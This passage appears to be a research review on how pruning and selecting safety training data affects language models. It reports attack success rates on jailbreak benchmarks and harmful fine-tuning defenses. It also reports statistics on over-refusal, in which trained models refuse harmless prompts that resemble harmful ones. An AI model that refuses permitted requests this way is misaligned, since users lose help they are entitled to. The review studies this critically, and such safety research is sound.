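This could help with the earlier example of a rare refusal and a labeling error, which had implicit gaps of −1 and −3. Suppose a reward model gives the refusal an external margin of 2 and the error a margin of −2, on the same scale. Their potentials are then 3 and 1, so the refusal ranks first, whereas a rule that kept the smallest implicit gaps would rank the error first. But the combined score depends on how well the reward model judges unusual requests. If it fails to recognize the refusal as correct and gives it −2 as well, the refusal's potential falls to −1, below the error's.

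Label noise and the choice of test also affect which pruning choice looks better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, hard pairs hurt results more on UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla data. Their main measure was chat quality, which may benefit from clear contrasts between good and bad answers. RewardBench includes closer comparisons, and hard pairs may be better training data for those.

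### Pruning safety preferences

Fewer studies prune pairs collected specifically for safety. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) pooled five such datasets into 259,000 pairs and compared several ways of choosing only 30,000 of them (11.6%). One baseline is again called SDPO and attributed to Gao and colleagues. The paper describes it as a preliminary DPO run that filters out unstable examples. This is closer to the original SDPO, but the description is too brief to confirm that the rule is the same.

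The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. AutoDAN, WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of attacks or harmful requests. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, and its column covers only the harmful ones.

| Training pairs | AutoDAN | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 51.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
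| Random 30,000 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| 30,000 chosen by SDPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| 30,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |

The SDPO model resisted every attack in the first three collections, but it also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which resemble harmful ones, like the teacher's role-play about stealing the moon. On XSTest, it complied with more harmful prompts than the model trained on random pairs.

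One possible explanation is that the model learned to refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak and based its refusals less on what the user wanted. The selection may have kept the clearest refusals and dropped pairs that mark the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. The evidence is thin, because the training recipe lists a single random seed and the paper gives no exact refusal rate on the same harmless prompts for the random subset. It reports only that the selection methods that need less compute did not show the problem.

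In smaller models, over-refusal rates with SDPO and random selection were similar. On 250 harmless XSTest prompts, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters had an over-refusal rate of 26.9% with SDPO and 24.4% with random selection. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the rates were 15.4% and 16.0%. Some of the other SDPO figures may be unreliable, because the paper lists identical utility scores for these two quite different models, which looks like a copying error.

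DOG-DPO itself selects for variety. It represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and turns this difference into a list of features φ. The strength q of a pair is the length of that list. The method then looks for a set S of pairs that makes

log det(L + εI), with L_ij = q_i q_j exp(−‖φ_i − φ_j‖² / 2σ²),

as large as possible, where I is the identity matrix, ε is a tiny constant and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For two pairs of strength 1 and similarity s, the determinant is about 1 − s². It is 0.02 if the pairs are nearly identical (s = 0.99) and 0.99 if they have little in common (s = 0.1). A second copy of a common refusal therefore adds almost nothing, while a new kind of refusal adds a lot.

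When the researchers dropped this preference for variety and selected by strength alone, the attack success rate rose from 10.5% to 25.5% on WildJailbreak and from 2.9% to 21.4% on AutoDAN. They describe the strongest pairs as uniformly easy examples with large margins, from which the model learns little. Their measure of strength is not the DPO margin, so this result is only indirect evidence about keep-easy rules, but it suggests that many clear examples of the same thing are a poor defense against varied attacks.

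Even a method that selects for variety can underweight rare pairs. To avoid selecting noise, DOG-DPO reduces the weight of features specific to one dataset when a pair is unusual for that dataset. The weight is exp(−d²/2), where d is the pair's distance from the dataset's average, adjusted for the dataset's usual spread. At a distance of 3, only about 1% of the signal from those features remains. This reduces the influence of mislabeled outliers, but also of correct refusals that resemble nothing else in the dataset.

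### Large margins and misleading cues

Some developers remove close safety pairs deliberately. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes two filters for pairs whose responses have a harm score S, where lower is safer. A pair stays in the training data only if

|S(rejected) − S(preferred)| > τ₁ and S(preferred) < τ₂.

The first condition removes pairs whose responses differ only slightly in safety, on the grounds that such pairs give a weak or misleading signal. The second removes pairs in which even the preferred response is harmful.

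This margin could exclude subtle cases, while a pair that contrasts a refusal with instructions for making a weapon would pass easily. Suppose one answer to the parent's question about fever syrup warns about the cold remedy and the other does not. Both are polite, medical in tone and free of anything a typical harm classifier looks for. If the scorer gives them nearly equal scores, the filter discards the pair, even though the missing warning could lead to an overdose.

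Preference pairs with a large difference between responses can also produce less safe models. *More is Less* (2025) compared two ways of creating safety pairs. In one, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In the other, the model wrote both and a reward model ranked them. The pairs with GPT-4o responses were easier to separate, and training loss on them quickly fell very low, but the resulting models had consistently high attack success rates. Training on the model's own responses was slower and produced safer models.

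The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial differences between the two writers instead of the difference between safe and unsafe content. The study compared data sources and did not test pruning, and it found no simple relation between separability and safety. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a low loss means a model has learned the intended behavior. A rule that keeps easy examples would favor the pairs that the model can solve by recognizing the writer.

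### Keeping hard pairs and training on them differently

Training can limit the damage from hard pairs without removing them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) notes that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback and the Argilla collection have ratings less than one point apart, so a strict margin filter would remove much of the data. It proposes DPO for the easy pairs and supervised training for the hard ones. Supervised training raises the probability of a response without contrasting it with another. A rare refusal in a hard pair would therefore remain in the data as a demonstration, even if the model could not yet learn the comparison.

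Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the hard pairs and trained on them last. They first let an untrained model answer each prompt, then measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe response or the unsafe one:

m = cos(answer, safe response) − cos(answer, unsafe response),

where cos is the similarity between numerical representations of two texts. A low or negative value means that the pair is hard. They divided the ranked data into three equal stages and, within each stage, gradually admitted harder pairs. After each stage, the current model replaced the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison.

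Before training, the researchers filtered preference pairs from two widely used collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. A GPT-4o-mini judge classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. Preferred responses can be unsafe because the labels only identify the safer of two responses, and both may be harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left roughly 11,000 of nearly 93,000 pairs.

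The same two collections also supplied about 45% of the pool that Zhang, Nian and colleagues pruned. In such data, a rule that removes hard pairs may improve safety mainly by removing confusing labels. The same rule could do harm if the data had already been carefully cleaned.

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the original safety behavior. Compared with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, it lowered the average rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the average success rate of five attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed at or near zero. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard, without the method's other changes, also lowered the harmful response rate for every model on every benchmark.

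In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models got worse when training reached the hardest pairs. Two likely reasons for the difference are the cleaned labels and the choice of measure, since a model can become safer without giving better general chat answers.

This study is also one of the few to report results for rare kinds of harm. The rare categories, which each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. In these categories, the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% with ordinary DPO to 7.5% with the new method, compared with a fall from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common categories. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of the training prompts, it fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

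Both models in each comparison had trained on the same rare examples, so the difference came from how each was trained on them. Having the examples in the dataset therefore does not guarantee good behavior. Even without pruning, models trained with ordinary DPO failed nearly twice as often in the rare categories as in the common ones.

The researchers also tried smaller datasets, drawing the same share of pairs at random from each of the three difficulty levels so that the hard pairs lost no more than the easy ones. With 75% of the data, their method matched or beat ordinary DPO on the full set for both models they tested. With 50%, it still did better on Llama but worse on Qwen. They did not try leaving out the hardest third, which would have shown whether the improvement on malware requests depended on the hard pairs or on the order of training.

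## Experiments that select safety fine-tuning data

In safety fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on demonstrations that pair each harmful prompt with a safe response, often a refusal. Several groups have studied which demonstrations to use, and one compared the hardest prompts with a random selection of the same size.

### The hardest half against a random half

Gupta and colleagues made this comparison on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, that had already been safety-trained. They ranked adversarial prompts by harmful rate, the share of a prompt's 64 sampled responses judged harmful. Excluding prompts with a rate of 0 or 1 left 2,388 eligible prompts for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one.

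For each eligible prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's own safe responses at random and used it in every training run. The runs therefore differed in which prompts the model saw, and in what order, but not in how good the responses were. They trained each model on:

- the hardest half of its pool
- a random half of its pool
- each of these halves, alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks and have helpful responses
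- ordinary harmless prompts, as a control for the general effects of fine-tuning

The table gives results, in percent, on held-out prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, which also supplied the adversarial training prompts. "Attacks" is the attack success rate, and "refusals" is the share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused.

| Training data | 8B: attacks | 8B: refusals | 3B: attacks | 3B: refusals |
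|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hardest half with harmless lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random half with harmless lookalikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

With the lookalikes mixed in, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest half let through about a third fewer attacks than the one trained on the random half. At 3 billion parameters, it let through half as many. Without the lookalikes, training on either half brought attack success close to zero, which left little room for a difference.

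Training on the hardest half also increased over-refusal. For every 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless lookalikes sent to the larger model, training on the hardest half instead of a random half would prevent 28 harmful responses and cause 190 more wrongful refusals. The pattern was the same on both measures for WildGuardMix, a second collection. On plain harmless prompts, refusals rose slightly for one model and fell slightly for the other.

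Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in the random half help a model better distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts that resemble them. Keeping only the hard examples could therefore help a model resist an unusual attack but also make it refuse a harmless request, such as the teacher's moon-theft role-play.

None of the runs trained on the easiest half of the pool, which a keep-easy rule would retain. A random half still contains about half of the hardest prompts. If attack success rose linearly as easier prompts replaced harder ones, training on the easiest half would leave it at 10.7% for the larger model, barely below the 11.5% before training, and at 10.2% for the smaller one. The relationship may not be linear, but the comparison suggests that models learn something from hard prompts that they don't learn from easy ones.

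The order of the examples may explain part of the gap, because the models trained on the hardest half from hardest to easiest and on the random half in random order. The training recipe also lists only one random seed, and both models belong to the same family.

The main limitation for rare cases is that Gupta and colleagues reported results for whole collections, not for each kind of harm. A prompt may have a high harmful rate because it uses a common trick that works on this model, so the hardest half of the prompts may not contain the rarest requests.

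*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) also describes excluding prompts with difficulty scores of 0 or 1, here before reinforcement learning. Neither method, therefore, trains the model on prompts it fails every time. After the exclusion, the researchers trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on only 400 harmful prompts and 220 harmless ones.

### Small sets that did well on standard tests

Two studies of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, cut about 40,000 safety examples to 1,000 or fewer.

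In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. One language model sorted the instructions into eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behavior, and another answered each instruction using a written policy for its category. The researchers then had the answers graded from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and kept only the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three.

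They then reduced the set to 1,000 in a way that protected variety. Each example x had a discard score

D(x) = p_s(x) × p_c(x),

where p_s is the share of the data from the same source and p_c is the share in the same category. If either share was below average, D was 0. The researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest score. For instance, an example from a source with 30% of the data and a category with 25% would score 0.075, while an example from a category with 2% would score 0 and stay.

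Training on these 1,000 examples raised the average share of safe responses on four tests by 40 percentage points across five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share rose from 55.7% to 94.6%.

Wang and colleagues compared their 1,000 selected examples with SafeChain, an existing dataset of 40,000. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe responses 93.3% of the time after training on the selected examples and 70.6% after training on all of SafeChain. It reached 83.9% with a different 1,000 of their examples, which had an average grade of 7.7. Better responses therefore seem to matter more than a larger dataset. But these comparisons did not include all 40,961 examples or a random 1,000 of them, so they don't show how much the model lost through selection.

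The grades do not measure difficulty, but they are probably related to it, because a model is more likely to make a mistake on an unusual request. The researchers protected categories only after using the grades to remove 94% of the examples. They acknowledge that some categories had too few high-quality examples left to balance the categories evenly.

The selection method in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* uses the model's internal state instead. A simple classifier estimates, at each point in the model's reasoning, how likely the model is to refuse. In poorly aligned models, this refusal score often rises as the model considers a harmful prompt, levels off and then collapses just before the answer. The researchers ranked examples by

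drop = highest refusal score during reasoning − refusal score at the end

and kept the 700 with the largest drops. The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for two reasoning models.

| Training data | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
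| 5,616 chosen by a language model | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples removed most of the vulnerability, but attacks still succeeded two to six times as often as after training on the full set. The table doesn't include a random set of 700 examples for comparison, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed.

This ranking favors hard examples in which the model recognizes the harm but complies anyway. If the refusal score rises to 0.9 and ends at 0.2, the drop is 0.7, and the method is likely to keep the example. If a request is so unusual that the model never recognizes it as harmful, the score might rise only to 0.2 and end at 0.1. The method is likely to discard that example because the drop is only 0.1, even though the model also complies. The classifier was trained to detect refusals mainly on direct harmful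 requests, so it may also be less accurate on unusual ones.

A small safety training set may also give less lasting protection. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) measured how harmful a model's output was after fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. With T-Vaccine, an existing defense against such fine-tuning, the harmful score was 64.3% when safety training had used 1,000 examples and 51.3% when it had used 5,000.

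Liu and colleagues also trained a selector to find the most useful examples. It gives more weight to examples that keep a model's loss on validation data low even after a simulated step of harmful training. After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the harmful score was 61% when the selector chose the examples and 65% when they were chosen at random. However, if the validation data lack a rare kind of request, little would lead the selector to favor training examples of that kind.

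### What the standard tests contain

Wang and colleagues tested their models on 1,033 prompts: 313 from StrongReject, 100 from JailbreakBench, 370 from WildChat and 250 from WildJailbreak. They removed training examples that closely resembled test prompts, so memorized answers alone don't explain the good results. The tests are fairly varied, since the JailbreakBench prompts cover 100 distinct kinds of misuse and the WildChat prompts come from real conversations.

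But the way the researchers selected prompts favored obvious harm. In each category, they took up to 100 WildChat conversations that scored highest on an automatic moderation system. A request that seems innocent until the reader notices one detail would be unlikely to score that high. When building the training data, they also excluded harmless instructions and borderline cases on which people might disagree.

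The questions about the charcoal barbecue and the fever syrup would therefore not have belonged in the training set, because neither is a request for anything harmful. Tests of whether a model refuses forbidden requests would also not measure whether it gives the right warning.

Even where the tests include uncommon requests, the results don't show how the models handled them. The percentages work out to about 68 unsafe responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training, 49 of them to WildChat prompts. Wang and colleagues reported results for each test but not for each kind of harm, so those failures could be spread evenly across the kinds of harm or concentrated in a few.

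Attack success rates can differ widely between categories. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports average success rates of at least 79% for categories that include high-risk medical or financial advice and phishing, but as low as 60% for some others. Two defenses lowered the overall rate but helped much more in some categories than in others. *MultiBreak* did not test data pruning, but its results give reason to doubt that a low average means a low rate in every category.

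The tests in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* have a similar limitation. The training examples and one of the two test sets came from WildJailbreak, so many of the attacks probably used techniques that also appeared in the training examples. The main results also don't include how often the models refused harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues did check for over-refusal. Two of their models avoided it only 68.9% of the time on average on XSTest. When they added harmless variants of the training prompts, that average rose to 78.1%, but the share of safe responses on the other tests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

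Together, the two studies give good evidence that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can teach a model to refuse common and obvious harmful requests, but little evidence about rare ones.

### Spreading a few examples across many harms

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary tasks can weaken its refusals, so developers often mix in some safety examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which ones to add. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 general instructions and 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

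A language model labeled each safety example with the kinds of harm it involved, so that the researchers could draw equal numbers from each category. Their behavior-aware version did the same with only the examples in which the response refused a harmful instruction. Another method chose the most typical examples, those closest to the average of their category in a numerical representation of the text.

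These are the attack success rates, in percent, on a benchmark called SALAD-Bench:

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal by category | Equal by category, refusals only | Most typical in each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 28.6 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 | 23.9 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

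Balancing the categories helped most when the researchers added few examples. With 150 examples, the behavior-aware method lowered attack success by 7 percentage points compared with random selection. With 1,000, the difference was less than one point and within the margin of error, perhaps because 1,000 random examples, 40% of the pool, already cover most categories well.

Selecting typical examples worked best with only 100 examples but did worse than random selection with 250 or more. This resembles the theoretical result that easy examples are more useful when data are scarce and hard ones when data are plentiful. The comparison is loose because an example far from its category's average is not necessarily hard, and each figure in that column comes from a single selection.

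Choosing only refusals removes some bad examples, such as one in which a user asks about the laws on store robberies in Kentucky and the response lectures the user about crime. But it also removes every helpful answer to a harmless request, including requests that look dangerous. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal on XSTest rose as they added more safety examples, which is another reason to keep some helpful answers.

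Another of their tests, BeaverTails, has 700 harmful prompts in 14 labeled categories, but they reported only the average harmfulness of the responses, so it is unclear whether balancing helped the rarest categories or improved all of them slightly. Researchers can also select for variety without harm labels by using a model's internal features, as in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026).

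### When removing hard examples preserves refusals

The strongest evidence against the concern about pruning comes from fine-tuning after alignment. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on harmless task data. They scored each example by the size of its gradient, which is essentially the GraNd score computed on the aligned model instead of early in training.

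In the first experiment, the researchers chose 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and measured attack success on 520 harmful prompts. The figures are percentages.

| Examples used | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Fifth with the largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random fifth | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Fifth closest to the median gradient | 5.8 | 4.9 |

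All three selections were the same size, so the differences came from the choice of examples. Training on the hardest examples reduced safety the most, and leaving them out preserved much of the model's original safety.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on four tasks in sequence. The next table gives average attack success rates, in percent, over the sequence.

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Fifth near the median | Fifth with the smallest gradients |
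|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The keep-easy rule in the last column was the safest choice for all three models. It lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points compared with keeping examples near the median. The rates varied widely during the sequence, especially for Llama, but the methods ranked in the same order for every model. On HarmBench, a broader collection of attacks, keeping examples near the median lowered Llama's attack success rate from 27.8% to 5.0%, compared with 17.2% for random selection.

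The hard examples were harmful because of their content, not merely because their large gradients made the model change too quickly. When the researchers capped the size of each training step and used all the data, attack success for Qwen2.5 fell only to 31.2%.

Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from Dolly and found that answers in the large-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, while those in the small-gradient group averaged 202. Many of the hard examples asked the model to classify something or answer a question in a few words. An aligned model tends to give longer answers, so training on very short ones pushes it away from its usual behavior. The researchers also found that this training moved the model's output closer to that of the model before alignment, which may explain why refusals weakened too.

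These hard examples were ordinary tasks whose short answers conflicted with the model's style, and they contained no safety lessons. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, each hard example paired an attack that often worked with a safe response for the model to learn. Removing hard examples can therefore protect refusals when the examples are ordinary tasks, but it can remove the examples that teach refusal when they are safety data.

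Gradient size alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures how strongly an example would change the model, not whether the change would be an improvement. Suppose a bank's training data include a customer complaint with the one-word answer "billing" and the request for a cheerful note to obtain an elderly neighbor's bank card and PIN, answered with a refusal. If the model would currently write the note, both examples may have large gradients. A filter that removes examples with large gradients would then delete both, even though training on the complaint could weaken the model's refusals and training on the refusal would correct a dangerous mistake.

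The rule that keeps examples near the median would also tend to remove refusals that the model already gives almost word for word, because their gradients are small. So developers who mix safety and task data have a reason to rank the two separately.

Gupta and colleagues' control run supports the distinction. After training on ordinary harmless prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 6.8% of the clearly harmful requests in a third test collection, up from 1.1% before training. It complied with 0.1% after training on the hardest half of the attacks, with or without harmless lookalikes.

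### The missing direct test

A direct test would prune safety data by difficulty, train one model on the pruned data and another on a random subset of the same size, and report results separately for each rare kind of harm. Three searches of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no such study, although one may exist.

The closest experiments each have some of the necessary parts:

| Study | What the researchers selected by | Random subset of the same size | Over-refusal | Results for rare harms |
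|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Difficulty of safety prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Response grades and category | No | Yes | No |
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Drop in refusal score | No | No | No |
| Pham and colleagues | Category and type of response | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bach and colleagues | Difficulty of task data | Yes | No | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Nothing, as smaller sets were random within each difficulty level | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |

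Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, came close to testing this question in a different setting. They trained a guard model, which checks whether a user's message breaks written policies but does not answer the message. Each training item paired a message with a policy, and the researchers estimated its difficulty from how often three models' verdicts matched.

They then pruned the data toward target shares of violations and of difficult items, both overall and within each category. The target for difficult items was about 14% in the first stage of training and 16% in the second. Such targets can prevent pruning from removing nearly all the difficult items in one category. But they pruned to balance the dataset, not to compare keeping difficult items with removing them, and the main results are scores for whole benchmarks.

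Gupta and colleagues' experiment would become a direct test with only two additions, a run on the easiest half of the pool and a harm label for each test prompt. A language model could supply the labels, as one did for Pham and colleagues' training data. The researchers could then check whether attack success rose most for the kinds of request that had lost the most training examples.

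## Data pipelines that discard hard prompts unintentionally

A dataset can lose its difficult examples even if nobody ranks them by difficulty. This can happen when a developer keeps a prompt only if a model succeeds at it, or only if several models agree about it. Either rule works much like a difficulty threshold, but the developer may overlook the losses because they didn't intend to prune.

### One attempt per prompt

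*Safety for Whom?* gives exact counts for one such pipeline. The researchers wanted an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They had the model write its own refusals, so that the training data would stay close to its usual style. The process had four steps:

1. They divided politics into subtopics and specific aims, and generated harmful requests in the voices of 38 invented personas.
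2. They added an instruction to refuse to each request and sampled one response from the Qwen model.
3. A classifier called WildGuard checked whether the response was a refusal.
4. If it was, they kept the request and the refusal as a training example. If not, they dropped the request.

In the run the researchers audited, 32,284 of 40,293 prompts passed and 8,009 (19.88%) did not. One failed because the software could not read WildGuard's output. The other 8,008 failed because the classifier found no refusal, even though the instruction had asked for one. Gupta and colleagues also dropped prompts that lacked a safe response to imitate, but they did so deliberately.

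The size of the loss depends on the model, the topic and the check. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), who developed the single-attempt method in *ThinkSafe*, lost only 0.16% of their harmful prompts with a Qwen model of the same size. They lost more with models that had weaker safety behavior, up to 12.86% with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their prompts covered general kinds of harm, and their classifier, Llama Guard, checked whether a response was safe, not whether it was a refusal.

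Llama Guard's elections category covers only false information about electoral systems and procedures, so a manipulative political essay could pass as safe. A check this lenient discards fewer prompts, but some of the prompts it keeps may be paired with the wrong response.

### Recovering the lost prompts

*Safety for Whom?* tests three repairs. One of them, Graft, gives each failed prompt a generic refusal that the model wrote for another prompt. The borrowed refusal must contain a typical refusal phrase and share few words with the prompt it came from. Graft gave all 8,009 failed prompts a response with little effort, but the responses don't address what the user asked. It also works only for refusals, because a helpful answer has to fit its question.

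Escalate retries the same prompt, first with the original instruction and then with a stronger one. In a slightly different pool of 40,480 prompts, it left only 79 (0.20%) without a refusal. The last method, Escalate+Graft, retries the prompts and then gives generic refusals to those that still fail.

### Were the lost prompts the hardest?

The researchers say only that the failed prompts "may be the hardest examples". They did not test this, and their counts are also consistent with bad luck. Suppose that every prompt had the same 19.88% chance of failing each time, and that Escalate made four attempts in all. The expected number of prompts left would be

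40,480 × 0.1988⁴ ≈ 63,

which is not far from 79. On the other hand, the later attempts used a stronger instruction, which may have rescued prompts that would have kept failing under the original one.

If failures were pure luck, a second attempt with the original instruction should have recovered about 80% of the lost prompts. A much lower rate would mean that some prompts were harder than others. The logs did not record how many prompts each attempt recovered.

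The researchers do not break down the 8,009 prompts by type either, although the pipeline stored each prompt's subtopic, persona and target length. The counts therefore show that a check for success removed a fifth of the data, but not whether it removed rare or difficult prompts more often than common ones.

They do give a breakdown for a separate set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about "attacks" in an election campaign. WildGuard rejected 157 of these 12,175 prompts as harmful. It rejected 0.8% of those built on words with two meanings, 3.5% of those with political metaphors and 6.3% of those written as journalism or satire. The last figure is only 6 of 95 prompts, and some of the rejected prompts may have been harmful. Still, the differences show that a check that removes few prompts overall can remove a several times larger share of some categories than of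 others.

Another check then removed 63 harmless prompts because the Qwen model did not give a verified helpful answer. Any prompts the model refused were examples of the mistake the data were meant to correct.

### Testing both sides of the boundary

The researchers created pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless, to measure whether a model refuses the right political requests. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy. The harmful prompt asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. The generator aimed for a clear difference in 40% of pairs, a borderline one in another 40% and a mixture in the rest.

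The test set contained 1,539 pairs, separate from those used for training. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from the training pairs to the single-attempt data cut refusals of harmless test prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusals of harmful test prompts from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones.

The next table compares versions of the Qwen model after 12 epochs. Figures are percentages of prompts refused, except in the last column, which gives the average percentage of unsafe responses on three general safety tests. SafeChain here means 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers from an existing dataset.

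| Training data | Harmful political prompts | Harmful half of pairs | Harmless half of pairs | Harmless XSTest prompts | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate, refusals only | 83.6 | 95.6 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Graft and SafeChain | 79.5 | 90.6 | 53.0 | 13.2 | 18.5 |
| Graft, SafeChain and harmless pair prompts | 82.8 | 87.8 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| Single attempt, SafeChain and harmless pair prompts | 74.8 | 87.4 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 19.0 |

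Before training, the model refused 9.5% of the harmful political prompts and 2.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and 26.3% of its responses on the general tests were unsafe. Training on refusals alone made it much safer, but also made it refuse most harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

The harmless prompts in the pairs corrected mistakes close to the political boundary but had no effect on XSTest. The same was broadly true of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose refusal rate fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the harmless prompts in the pairs and from 85.3% to 81.0% on the harmful ones. Recovering missing refusals therefore does little to teach a model where to stop refusing, because the model needs harmless examples from the same area to learn this.

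### Did recovering the prompts help?

The last two rows of the table come closest to comparing the repaired data with the single-attempt data. The model trained on the repaired data refused 8 percentage points more of the harmful political prompts, about twice the largest difference seen between two runs of the same recipe. But the two models refused almost the same share of the harmful halves of the pairs. The model trained on the repaired data also refused about 4 points more of the harmless XSTest prompts.

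Even the 8-point gain may not come from the recovered prompts. The repaired data contained about 7,900 more refusals than the single-attempt data, and any extra refusals might have had the same effect. Removing 8,009 random prompts from the repaired data and training again would separate the two explanations. The harmless pair prompts in the two versions also came from slightly different builds, which might have affected the result.

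Over-refusal varied with the harmless data. After four epochs with SafeChain's answers, the model refused 15.2% of harmless XSTest prompts with single-attempt data and 25.2% with Graft. When the researchers replaced those answers with ones the Qwen model had written itself, the rates were 5.2% and 4.4%, a difference of only two of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

The choice of repair had no consistent effect either. With SafeChain added, the Qwen model refused 84.2% of harmful political prompts after Escalate and 79.5% after Graft, but the DeepSeek model refused 54.4% after Escalate and 79.2% after Graft. The researchers decline to rank the methods.

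### Requiring five safe responses out of five

Some pipelines use a stricter check that is almost certain to discard hard prompts. *SafeChain* (2025) starts from 50,000 instructions. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each one five times, and the developers kept an instruction only if Llama Guard classified all five answers as safe, which left 40,000 instructions.

If a model answers a prompt safely with probability a, the chance of keeping the prompt is

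P(kept) = a⁵.

A prompt that the model answers safely 99% of the time has a 95% chance of being kept. At 90% the chance is 59%, and at 50% it is 3%. Lee and colleagues point out that the rule strongly favors prompts the model already handles safely.

They tested this rule on their own Qwen models, without the instruction to refuse. They measured safety by averaging the harmful response rates on three tests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on prompts with five safe responses, and 4.5% after training on data from the single-attempt method.

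This is a large difference, but the instruction to refuse changed both the responses and the selection of prompts. A fair test of the selection would keep the responses the same and vary only which prompts stay in the data.

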